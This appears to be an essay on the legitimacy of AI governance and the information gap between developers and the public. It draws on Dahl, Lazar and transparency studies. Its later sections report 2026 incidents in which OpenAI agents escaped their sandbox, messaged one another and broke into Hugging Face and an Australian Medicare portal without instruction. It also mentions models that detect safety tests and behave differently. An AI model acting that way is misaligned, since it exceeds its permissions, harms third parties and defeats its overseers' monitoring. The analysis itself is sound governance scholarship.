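A government also has to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to control at first, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commission could do something about the dust, but it could not have foreseen what cars would do to cities.

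Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he wanted decisions that people could correct cheaply and quickly once they discovered a mistake. For AI, this would count against publishing the parameters of a model with poorly understood abilities, because the developer can't recall the copies. It would favour releasing the model to a few users first.

The developer of a frontier model may learn about a dangerous ability or a pattern of bad behaviour months before anyone else, whereas in the simple form of the dilemma everyone is ignorant at first. During those months, control is still fairly easy and the developer already knows why it is needed, but the people with the authority to act do not. Closing the information gap would let them use that time. It would help less with effects that developers can't foresee either, such as what happens to wages or elections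 after a billion people start using a model.

### Dahl on nuclear weapons and rule by experts

*Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, a short book by the political scientist Robert Dahl, examines the argument that decisions about difficult and dangerous subjects should be left to the people who understand them. Dahl based a lecture he gave in Chile, *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), on the book. By "guardians" he meant rulers who know what is good for the public and are virtuous enough to pursue it. Plato wanted philosophers in this role, and Lenin claimed it for a party that supposedly understood the laws of history. Dahl thought that nuclear weapons were probably the strongest case for guardianship, since few subjects are as complex and none could affect so many people.

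Dahl's first reply was that decisions about nuclear weapons are partly moral. He asked whether starting a nuclear war could ever be right, whether a country may threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight, when it may use the weapons, what it may aim at and when it should give in. Even the seemingly technical choice of targets raises moral questions. A German war game in 1962 resulted in between 10 and 15 million simulated deaths, although the players had picked only military targets. Someone who can calculate a warhead's effects has no special ability to judge how many deaths a military aim is worth, and Dahl suspected that the work might even dull a person's moral sense.

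Dahl argued that training experts in ethics as well would not justify guardianship, because no existing science combines the moral and technical knowledge that governing requires. He suggested testing any would-be guardian by asking for policies in a dozen fields and having specialists in each field mark the answers. He added that technical judgements often rest on plain assumptions about how the world works. For example, when the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single-warhead missiles.

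Dahl's argument about risk applies most directly to AI. He compared two strategies, one with a better chance of avoiding nuclear war and the other with fewer deaths if war came. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first carries a 5 percent chance of a war that kills everyone in the country, and the second a 20 percent chance of a war that kills a quarter of them. The expected death toll is 5 percent of the population either way. Someone who cares most about avoiding war will choose the first strategy, someone who cares most about the country's survival will choose the second, and physics cannot settle which of them is right. In reality, even the probabilities would be rough guesses.

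Experts can't make this moral choice for the public, but the public still needs their facts to make it. If experts discovered that the first strategy carried a 50 percent chance of war, almost everybody would reject it, whatever their values.

Knowing more doesn't by itself give anyone a right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund, whose work Rost summarises, calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". Joseph Raz offers experts a better defence. On his view, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. People don't need to understand the authority's reasoning, but as Rost notes, they must be able to check its record. A company that conceals its failures couldn't use this defence, however skilled its staff.

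Dahl accepted that citizens delegate authority, as long as they can take it back. He saw a danger when people know too little even to judge on what terms they can safely delegate. In a passage from his book quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*, he described such people as having "alienated" their authority, so that guardians rule in fact while the outward forms of democracy remain. In a review of the book, *Dahl, Robert. Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Schaefer (1986) accepted that better-informed bodies may have to decide some things for the public, but argued that crediting them with better moral judgement as well turns citizens into political children.

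Ordinary citizens make mistakes too. Dahl replied that citizens can learn from their mistakes, but this reply is weaker when one mistake could be final. He also argued, more cautiously, that anyone who wants to avoid the worst outcome should prefer democracy, because an imperfect democracy is a misfortune for its people but an imperfect dictatorship is abominable.

Dahl's remedy was to make citizens better informed, and *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (Dahl, 1987) repeats his proposals. Commissions of scholars would use interactive television to explain the main issues, the options and their likely results at several levels of difficulty. A "minipopulus" of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens would spend a year on a single issue, with advice from scholars, and then rank the options. A separate minipopulus could choose which issues deserved attention. A minipopulus would not make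 laws, but a decision-maker who disagreed with it would have to explain why. Its ranking would show what the whole public might want if it were equally well informed.

Dahl worried that the scholars might become guardians under another name, so he wanted professional associations and learned academies to appoint them, not the government. With AI, the more basic problem is that scholars outside the companies may not know enough. The thousand citizens of a minipopulus could spend a year learning from professors who had never had access to the model in question. They also couldn't put a model on their agenda if they had never heard of it.

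Other writers doubt that such bodies would be enough, or question how large a role they should have. Fishkin (2018), in *Random Assemblies for Lawmaking*, argues that a random sample of citizens can usefully have an official role in lawmaking but sees serious problems with giving it a full one. Foreign Policy In Focus dismisses the proposals as tweaks and favors abolishing nuclear weapons instead.

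van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, also concludes that no approach to nuclear strategy makes the weapons compatible enough with democracy. American presidents have had sole legal authority to start a nuclear war since 1945, and van Buuren, in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, recalls Richard Nixon boasting in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and millions of people would be dead in 25 minutes. AI need not concentrate power to that degree, since a government doesn't have to be able to use it within minutes. But an AI company can already make some of its choices without asking anyone outside, and few citizens know enough to say on what terms that would be safe.

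### An unreleased model that builds its successor

Suppose a company trains a model that can do much of its researchers' work. The directors use it to design and train the next model, and they tell nobody outside the company because no law requires them to. Six months later, the company has a far more capable model, and nothing has gone wrong.

A decision that an AI company keeps secret has no legitimacy yet in Weber's sense, because nobody outside the company has had the chance to accept or reject it. If the public finds out later and approves, that will show only that people liked the result.

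The company's best defense is the outcome. If the successor cures diseases and harms nobody, the public has gained. But Scharpf's output legitimacy also requires institutions that guard against self-serving rulers. Here nobody independent could have stopped the directors if they had put profit ahead of safety, so from the public's point of view the good result was luck.

The obvious objection under the input standard is that nobody affected had a say. The company could reply that elected legislators knew firms were using AI to build AI and chose not to regulate it. This reply has some force if the legislators understood how far the practice had gone. But if they imagined a tool that helped engineers write code, they hadn't agreed to a model that takes over most of the research. Schmidt would presumably fault the process for shutting everyone out, and on her view the company's efficient internal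 procedures wouldn't make up for that.

Even if the company had excellent reasons for its decision, a follower of Rawls would object that the people whose lives may change never heard them. Rawls applied public reason to the basic questions that states decide, not to the internal affairs of private bodies, so his principle applies more directly to the government, which owes citizens a justification for leaving such a choice to a company. Whether companies themselves must meet democratic standards is disputed.

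Pettit's theory is the most severe if the successor model lets the company interfere in other people's lives as it pleases, for instance by breaking into their computers. Those people then depend on the company's goodwill, even if it never abuses the power. If the successor is only better at summarising contracts, the objection mostly does not apply. The answer therefore depends on how transformative the model is, which only the company knows.

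By Bovens's definition, the directors may still be accountable to their shareholders, who can question and remove them, but they are not accountable to anyone who represents the wider public. By Dahl's standard, the public has not delegated the decision, because people can't set terms for a choice they don't know someone is making.

The verdicts differ more if the company discloses the project. It might announce the project publicly when nobody has the power to stop it, or report it confidentially to a regulator that does.

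| Standard | Announced, but nobody can stop it | Reported in confidence to a regulator that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Outsiders can spot dangers but can't correct them | The regulator can correct mistakes if it understands the project |
| Input | Voters can press for a new law, perhaps too late | Elected politicians can act through the regulator, but voters can't judge how well they do |
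| Public reasons | Met if the company explains itself in terms that people can assess | Only officials hear the reasons |
| Non-domination | People know about the power and are still subject to it | Better, if citizens control the regulator |
| Accountability | The company is transparent but need not answer questions | Met if the regulator asks questions and can impose consequences |

The timing of the report also matters. Bovens treats accountability as coming after the fact, so a company that reported the project after six months could still answer questions and face a penalty. By then the successor would exist, the company's staff would rely on it, and they might already be using it to develop the next model.

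## Does the gap make AI decisions illegitimate, or is public ignorance normal?

People take medicines, cross bridges and keep money in banks without understanding any of them, and few conclude that the authorities in charge have no right to decide. Anyone who thinks the information gap undermines the legitimacy of AI companies' decisions therefore has to explain why AI is different. The argument runs like this:

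1. Frontier developers make some decisions that bind or endanger everyone.
2. Whoever holds power of that kind must answer to the people subject to it.
3. People can't hold anyone to account for what they can't see.
4. Only the developers can see many of the facts that matter.
5. So the developers' exclusive knowledge undermines the legitimacy of those decisions.

The philosopher Seth Lazar gives the most detailed defense of the view that legitimacy depends on what the public can see. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that it isn't enough for power to serve good ends. The people who hold it must also have the right to hold it and follow proper rules, and the community must be able to find out whether they meet both conditions.

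Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. You can't tell the constable from any other stranger giving you orders, so in Lazar's view the constable has no authority over you, even though the town did appoint them.

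Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the individual who was refused a loan or a visa. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn which rules a company applied, what evidence it used, who made the choice and who gave them the right to make it. AI companies could supply most of this information today. They don't have to explain every decision, or how the numbers inside a model produce an answer.

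### Do AI companies govern anyone?

Lazar's argument is about power that people use to govern, such as setting the rules for what a chatbot will refuse to do. A company that trains a dangerous model doesn't govern anybody in this sense. But residents of a town have a good claim to know about explosives that a firm stores nearby, even though the firm doesn't govern them either. Lazar's own idea of liberty includes protection from the risk of wrongful interference, so his reasoning can probably extend to companies that endanger people without governing them.

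Some writers deny that AI creates any special need for legitimation. Himmelreich (2022) gives this as one of five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI in *Against “Democratizing AI”*. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) set out the reasoning in *Beyond Participatory AI*. Democratic participation is slow and expensive and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification, such as that the decisions coerce people or pervasively affect their lives. Himmelreich thinks AI adds neither coercion nor pervasive effects, because a court that starts using an algorithm was already coercive, and the pervasive effects come from the society around the algorithm.

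Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that hospitals, banks and courts now rely on AI so heavily that nobody can live an ordinary life without being subject to it. Taylor (2021), in *Public Actors Without Public Values*, also observes that people are losing the ability to opt out of dealing with technology firms. This reply stretches the word "coercion", since nobody can easily avoid electricity either, but we don't normally say the power company coerces us. Himmelreich's point works well for an algorithm that a court adopts, but less well for a model that can break into computer networks, because that danger doesn't come from an existing coercive institution. Himmelreich was also writing ten months before ChatGPT appeared.

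At the other extreme, Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone. That seems too broad, because the price of wheat affects nearly everyone too. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a narrower test. The moral case for sharing a decision with the public is stronger if outsiders experience some of its harms or benefits, if they can't reasonably opt out, and if the effects are large enough to justify the effort. A company's choice of how safe a model must be before release passes this test, but its choice of subscription price doesn't. The argument from the information gap therefore applies to a small but important part of what AI companies do.

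### Customers, shareholders and the law

One view is that AI companies no more need a public mandate for their decisions than a baker needs one to change a recipe. Customers can go elsewhere, shareholders can replace a bad manager, and the law forbids whatever the legislature considers too harmful. If voters want to restrain AI companies, they can elect politicians who will, and until then a company that obeys the law doesn't have to justify itself further to the public. This view has some appeal, because a society in which every powerful business had to answer to everybody would leave people little freedom to start or run one.

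Lazar argues that customers' consent doesn't settle the matter, because customers can't consent on behalf of other people and because consent carries little weight when refusing would mean withdrawing from most of modern life. The first reason is especially clear with dangerous models. Criminals could use one to shut down a hospital's computers, harming patients who may never have been the developer's customers.

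Obeying the law is a better defence, but as with the company that secretly used one model to build the next, it works only if legislators understood what they were permitting. A company that relies on this defence needs lawmakers to be well informed, so it can't use it to justify withholding information from them.

Companies may not have to meet the same standards as states. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), which covers automated decisions about things like jobs and credit, argues that private power also needs legitimation, but that the right method depends on the kind of power and on each method's drawbacks. On that approach, an AI company wouldn't have to hold elections, though it might have to tell an independent body what it knows and give outsiders a way to object.

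A company can't give itself the authority to decide for others. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal distinguish "democratic agents", which decide on behalf of others with authority someone has given them, from "agents of democracy", which only strengthen democratic values such as openness. The Red Cross is a democratic agent in this sense when it monitors humanitarian law, because states gave it that task in the Geneva Conventions. When an AI company helps a government write rules, it represents only itself. It can become an agent of democracy by publishing what it knows, but publishing doesn't make it a democratic agent.

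Abiri reaches a similar conclusion about companies' internal procedures. Meta set up an Oversight Board that works rather like a court and publishes reasoned rulings on what users may post. Such a body can make Meta's decisions fairer and less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta's authority to make them.

### Trusting experts nobody can check

The most serious objection is that people constantly rely on experts whose work they can't see or couldn't follow. Patients take drugs that an agency approved on evidence they will never read. Central bankers set interest rates using models that few voters could understand. The philosopher John Hardwig, whose work Rost (2026) discusses in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argued that modern knowledge makes this dependence unavoidable. He also thought it rational, because experts check and contradict one another, and outsiders can learn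 something from watching them. If people can't hold anyone to account for what they can't see, then drug agencies and central banks seem illegitimate too.

Lazar responds that ignorance is tolerable in medicine because trials show whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors mostly want what their patients want. A trial can compare people who took a drug with people who took a placebo even if nobody knows why the drug works. No one can run a trial like that on a catastrophe, and a developer that profits from releasing a model doesn't have quite the same interests as the people the model might harm.

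Central banks are a closer match, because voters have to accept decisions that may leave them worse off. In an earlier paper, Rost notes that delegation to such bodies works because legislatures and voters can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. A British voter who can't follow the Bank of England's forecasts can still see whether inflation rose or fell, and the figure comes from a statistics office separate from the Bank.

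So it is normal for most citizens to know very little, but much less normal for everyone who could act on their behalf to know very little too. The third premise should therefore say that people can't hold anyone to account for what neither they nor anyone answerable to them can see. Lazar accepts roughly this when secrecy is necessary. An army can't explain its use of AI to the enemy, but it can explain it in a secure room to representatives of the people it defends.

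One could still object that a court can punish a brewery for selling poisoned beer without knowing what went wrong in the vats. Rost similarly points out that a regulator can order a company to shut a system down without understanding how it works. Holding someone to account therefore takes less knowledge than one might think, but the court has to know that people fell ill and that the beer was to blame, and the regulator needs some reason to give the order. If the system runs only inside the company, the regulator may not have a reason.

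### Six arrangements, six standards

Rost's April 2026 paper also compares how well six arrangements meet the demands of political theory. Five govern AI, and the sixth is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspections of nuclear material are often proposed as a model for AI. Rost judges each arrangement by the legitimacy of its reasons, its accountability and its protection against domination. Three further standards are corrigibility (whether outsiders can correct or stop a system), subsidiarity (whether decisions are made at the lowest level that can handle them) and resilience (whether the arrangement can survive the failure of one of its parts).

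| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Non-domination | Corrigibility | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
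| IAEA nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing | Strained | Strained | Failing |

Among the arrangements for AI, medical device regulation does best, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can find out whether a device works and act for patients. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, about three quarters of them in radiology. It publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of harmful events and can recall a device. Manufacturers can also get advance approval for a defined range of changes, and only changes outside that range need a new review. Few patients could say whether the software reading their scan works well, but the FDA can check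 for them. This supports the revised premise that somebody answerable to the public has to know, but not everybody does.

AI companies' voluntary commitments fail on four standards. The companies write the commitments, run the tests and interpret the results, and no outside body can make them justify a change. The one exception in the table, which offers the public little reassurance, is corrigibility. Rost rates the companies above the UK institute on it because a company can correct its own models, while the institute can't force anyone to make corrections.

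Rost also argues that the value of disclosure depends on why overseers lack information. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a fairly simple statistical model that its owner protects as a trade secret. Researchers found it little better at prediction than untrained volunteers. If the owner had to reveal the method, any competent statistician could check it. Some frontier models, by contrast, can detect a safety test and behave differently during it. An evaluator with every file the company has might still not know how such a model will behave after release.

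That limits what disclosure can do, but it isn't an information gap in the usual sense, since the model may mislead its developer too. The public would then be complaining that the company went ahead without knowing, not that it hid what it knew. Whether to accept such a risk is the sort of question Dahl thought no expert could settle for everyone else, and the public would still need to know that the company was guessing.

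Rost argues that disclosure cannot fix company self-governance either, because the company has no outside overseer to receive the information. This overstates the difficulty, since a legislature can create an overseer, and Rost treats compulsory regulation as a workable remedy for some of the same failures.

The comparison has serious limits, most of which Rost acknowledges. Rost devised the framework, chose the cases and made all 36 ratings, and also runs an institute that studies the governance of superintelligence. Rost considers three of the ratings borderline. The EU AI Act's ratings predate August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over frontier developers.

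The sample also can't separate the effects of weak institutions from those of capable systems. The FDA has been regulating since 1906, while the voluntary commitments date only from 2023 and cover the most capable models. The commitments may fail because the models are too hard to judge, or because nobody has power over the companies. The other four AI arrangements, ordered from the least capable systems to the most, have 3, 1, 3 and 4 strained or failing ratings, which shows no clear trend. Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis for other raters to test.

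### Could governments abuse what they learn?

A government that learns what AI companies know might misuse it. Test results that show how a model breaks into networks could help a spy agency do the same. Officials could pass one company's secrets to a rival with better political connections. Ovadya and colleagues point out that elected politicians as well as autocrats may try to entrench their own power. Where leaders try this, a company's secrecy could protect citizens from their government.

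Lazar's standards apply to governments at least as strictly as to companies. One of his examples is Robodebt, an automated system the Australian government used to send thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. Many of the demands were wrong, and the errors mostly affected people who could least afford them. A class action against the government revealed that the errors occurred because the system had improperly averaged people's incomes. The government's secrecy had kept the mistake hidden, and a court outside the government's control helped expose it.

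The danger of abuse is therefore a reason to divide the knowledge among bodies that can check one another, such as an agency, a parliamentary committee and the courts, and to hand over no more than the task requires. An official may need to know that a model can attack a power grid, but not how to do it. But this assumes that the checks work. If a ruler controls the courts and the legislature, giving that ruler's officials a company's most sensitive findings could leave everyone worse off, and the argument for doing so is weak.

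Even an honest regulator may give the public little say. Unver argues in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that the EU AI Act leaves choices about fairness and acceptable risk to technical standards bodies, where industry and technical experts dominate and ordinary citizens rarely take part. If companies shared their knowledge only with bodies like these, regulation might improve safety without becoming much more democratic.

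### Does the public have to take part?

Himmelreich rejects broader public participation as a solution. He doubts that AI needs special legitimation, and he argues that broad participation would duplicate existing institutions, use up resources in ways that lead to injustice, create its own moral blind spots and do little about the injustices that prompt people to ask for it. For example, a consultation about model testing could favor lobbyists, who are paid to spend a week on it, over people such as a nurse with two children, who would have to take part unpaid.

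Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation takes a lot of resources and that not everyone can take part in everything. They want representative groups with real power to decide, and think these are worth the resources. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further and reject eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions.

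Most of this dispute doesn't affect the argument from the information gap. Himmelreich would instead make the existing administration more democratic, and officials can't supervise AI companies well without knowing what the companies are doing. Someone who thinks citizens' panels are a waste of money can therefore still support strict disclosure duties, and might even have more reason to, since officials would be doing all the supervision.

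Participation can also go wrong when the people in power run it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, warn that powerful organisations can hold a consultation, claim to have considered every side and carry on as before. AI companies have run several consultations of their own, so we can examine what the public got to decide.

### What AI companies asked the public

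Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom were working at Meta, grade such efforts from 0 to 5. At level 0 the company decides alone. At level 1 it chooses the question, listens to the answer and interprets it as it likes. At level 2 the public's decision takes effect unless the company overrules it under a procedure or criteria set in advance, and at level 3 the company can't overrule it. Level 4 adds a promise to hold a binding process whenever some condition is met, for example before releasing a new model. At level 5 the public also controls when and how these processes happen.

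In 2023 Anthropic ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for its chatbot, Claude, to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some principles and used the result to train a research model. It later used one clause in training a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues put the exercise at level 1. They think Anthropic could have reached level 2 by setting rules in advance for how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it could reject them. People outside the United States had no vote, though many use Claude.

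Meta's Community Forums bring together groups that are meant to represent the public. Their conclusions inform the company's policies and products but don't bind it, so the Forums are also at level 1. Meta has agreed to be bound by the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, though not by its advice on general policy. But the Board isn't meant to represent the public.

OpenAI's programme Democratic Inputs to AI gave grants to outside teams to develop and test ways of consulting people. It did not hold a public vote. The forum essay *why most efforts towards democratic ai fall short* points out that the teams could only advise OpenAI, which kept all the power to decide, and likens the programme to market research.

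In each of these cases the company set the task and kept the final say, which seems to be typical. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners that suggest commercial labs mostly want quick comments on narrow subjects and seldom let the public help decide which problems to work on. Maas and Moreno Inglés add that people who take part in designing an AI system often can't reject it. Someone asked how a company's chatbot should discuss religion, for example, has no way to answer that the company shouldn't train a more powerful one.

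Ovadya and colleagues are more hopeful, because companies have direct access to the facts and can act faster than legislatures, and small trials may teach them how to run bigger ones. They also warn against moving up the levels too quickly, because participants who lack important information could bind a company to a bad decision.

Making a consultation binding would therefore not be enough. Cohen and Suzor argue that people need information from independent sources to challenge a company's decisions. Suppose a company promised to let 1,000 citizens decide whether to release a model, but supplied all the evidence itself. It could influence the vote by leaving out the tests that went badly, and the citizens would have no way of noticing.

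## What happened when companies decided for themselves what to report?

AI companies have mostly been free to choose what evidence about their models the public sees. Researchers have measured how much the companies shared and whether they kept their promises to governments. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a company, a government agency and others. Documents published afterwards show who knew what, in places hour by hour.

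### Scores for openness

Since 2023, researchers have graded AI developers on how much they disclose about their flagship foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people adapt to many uses. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators on subjects such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. For the first edition, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers gathered public information on 10 companies, scored it and let the companies dispute the results. For the second edition, in May 2024, they asked developers to submit their own reports. Fourteen did, and some disclosed information they had never published before.

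In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. They disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models after release. The companies fell into three clusters, with scores around 75, 35 and 15 (Stanford University, 2025).

Part of the fall comes from changes in the grading. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers updated their indicators for the first time in 2025 and graded a slightly different set of companies. The new indicators also make Meta's drop from 60 to 31 harder to interpret. A clearer sign of declining transparency is that fewer companies cooperated. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, only seven submitted reports in 2025, half as many as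 in 2024. The researchers had to write the reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

A high score means that a company discloses a lot, not that its models are safe. IBM came first, and its models are not among the most capable. Stanford HAI concludes from the wide spread of scores that openness depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, a regulator that relies on voluntary disclosure will learn most about the companies most willing to disclose, which may not be the ones it worries about.

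### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to share information with governments and one another about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores all 16 companies. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, the top six scored at least 66 percent, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' parameters from theft.

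Those zeros are hard to interpret because the researchers could score only what companies had made public. A company that scored zero may have failed to protect its models, or it may have protected them well and seen no reason to disclose how.

The July commitments also applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company slightly behind the leaders had promised nothing about its next model. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

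Companies have since made similar distinctions themselves. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and said it wasn't a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March, called it experimental, and published the safety information about three weeks later.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and limit severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories.

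It is much harder to tell whether a company is following its framework than whether it has published one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the other 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. The more serious problem they found is that the frameworks are often too vague for readers to predict what a company would do in a given situation or work out afterwards whether it kept its word. If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards, for example, an outsider will struggle to prove that it broke the promise.

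Companies can also change a promise once it becomes inconvenient. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports on the latest AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models reached certain levels of danger.

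### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. According to a technical report OpenAI published that August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking skills, and those on call decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights this decision.

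A second alarm followed on 5 July. This time the responders found a serious compromise of OpenAI's research systems, shut down the affected service and told its maker about the flaw. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response didn't realise how much the agents' messages mattered. Staff resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents got out again the next day.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. It went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*), and it told the public on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe. After another alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators linked the intrusion to the company's models on 20 July. They told Hugging Face that day, and OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

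Once OpenAI's investigators understood what had happened, the company told the victim within hours and the public within a day. The longer delay came earlier, when some employees had seen the warning signs but the people who could have acted had not understood them. A rule requiring companies to report what they know would have been hard to apply here, because someone would have had to decide whose knowledge counted as OpenAI's.

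OpenAI might not have been able to keep its role secret for long anyway. When the two companies compared findings, Hugging Face said its own investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

The company still had a good deal of control over the story. In the headline of its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the two companies "partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The headline omitted that one partner's models had broken into the other's systems, although the text below made this clear. OpenAI also described the more capable of the models as "pre-release". A week later it added that the model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release.

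The public couldn't read about the June alarm until 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report and the outside investigators published theirs. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. For instance, the agents had used an account at another service during the attack, which OpenAI's report calls only "Organization 1".

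### Who knew about the Medicare breach

OpenAI found another intrusion while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face affair. In June its staff had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent got into non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. On 23 November 2026, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, used these documents to reconstruct most of this timeline.

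| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 1 September | OpenAI's Sam Altman meets the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and the breach doesn't come up |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email in their daily check |
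| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, rate the impact "low", tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | Advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, hear of it |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security office hear of it |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
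| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach |

The entry for 1 September comes from a Guardian Australia report that the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*.

Published sources give different dates for the breach. The documents put it between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California, and most news reports use the California date. The Associated Press at first gave the date as 18 July. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) carries the corrected story, while KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* has the wrong month. The error makes OpenAI look better because it shortens the apparent time between the breach and the email from 84 days to 54.

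Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. Counting from 18 June, the Australian public waited 98 days to learn of the breach. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice it and at least 29 more to email the government, which then had the email for the last 14. Faster notification would have shortened the wait by less than half, because for most of that time, as far as the documents show, nobody at OpenAI or in the government knew that anything had happened.

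OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts before contacting anyone, and accepted that this was a mistake. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company now understands "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

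### An email about a vulnerability

OpenAI's choice of inbox looks strange for news of this kind, but someone there may have handled the breach like any other bug. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, staff who find a security flaw in somebody else's software report it privately and follow the recipient's own procedure for receiving such reports. Services Australia's procedure was to use the public inbox. Unlike an ordinary bug report, though, this one concerned a flaw that OpenAI's agent had already used to get in.

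In its email to the agency, OpenAI said that one of its models had identified a "security vulnerability". It disclosed that the model had read internal files and written a small test file to the server. It also said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, and offered a briefing. Nothing in the quoted passages appears to be false, but the reader has to work out from them that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to, which is the part that would have alarmed a minister. Guardian Australia later reported that staff had used AI to write parts of the email, though people checked the final version.

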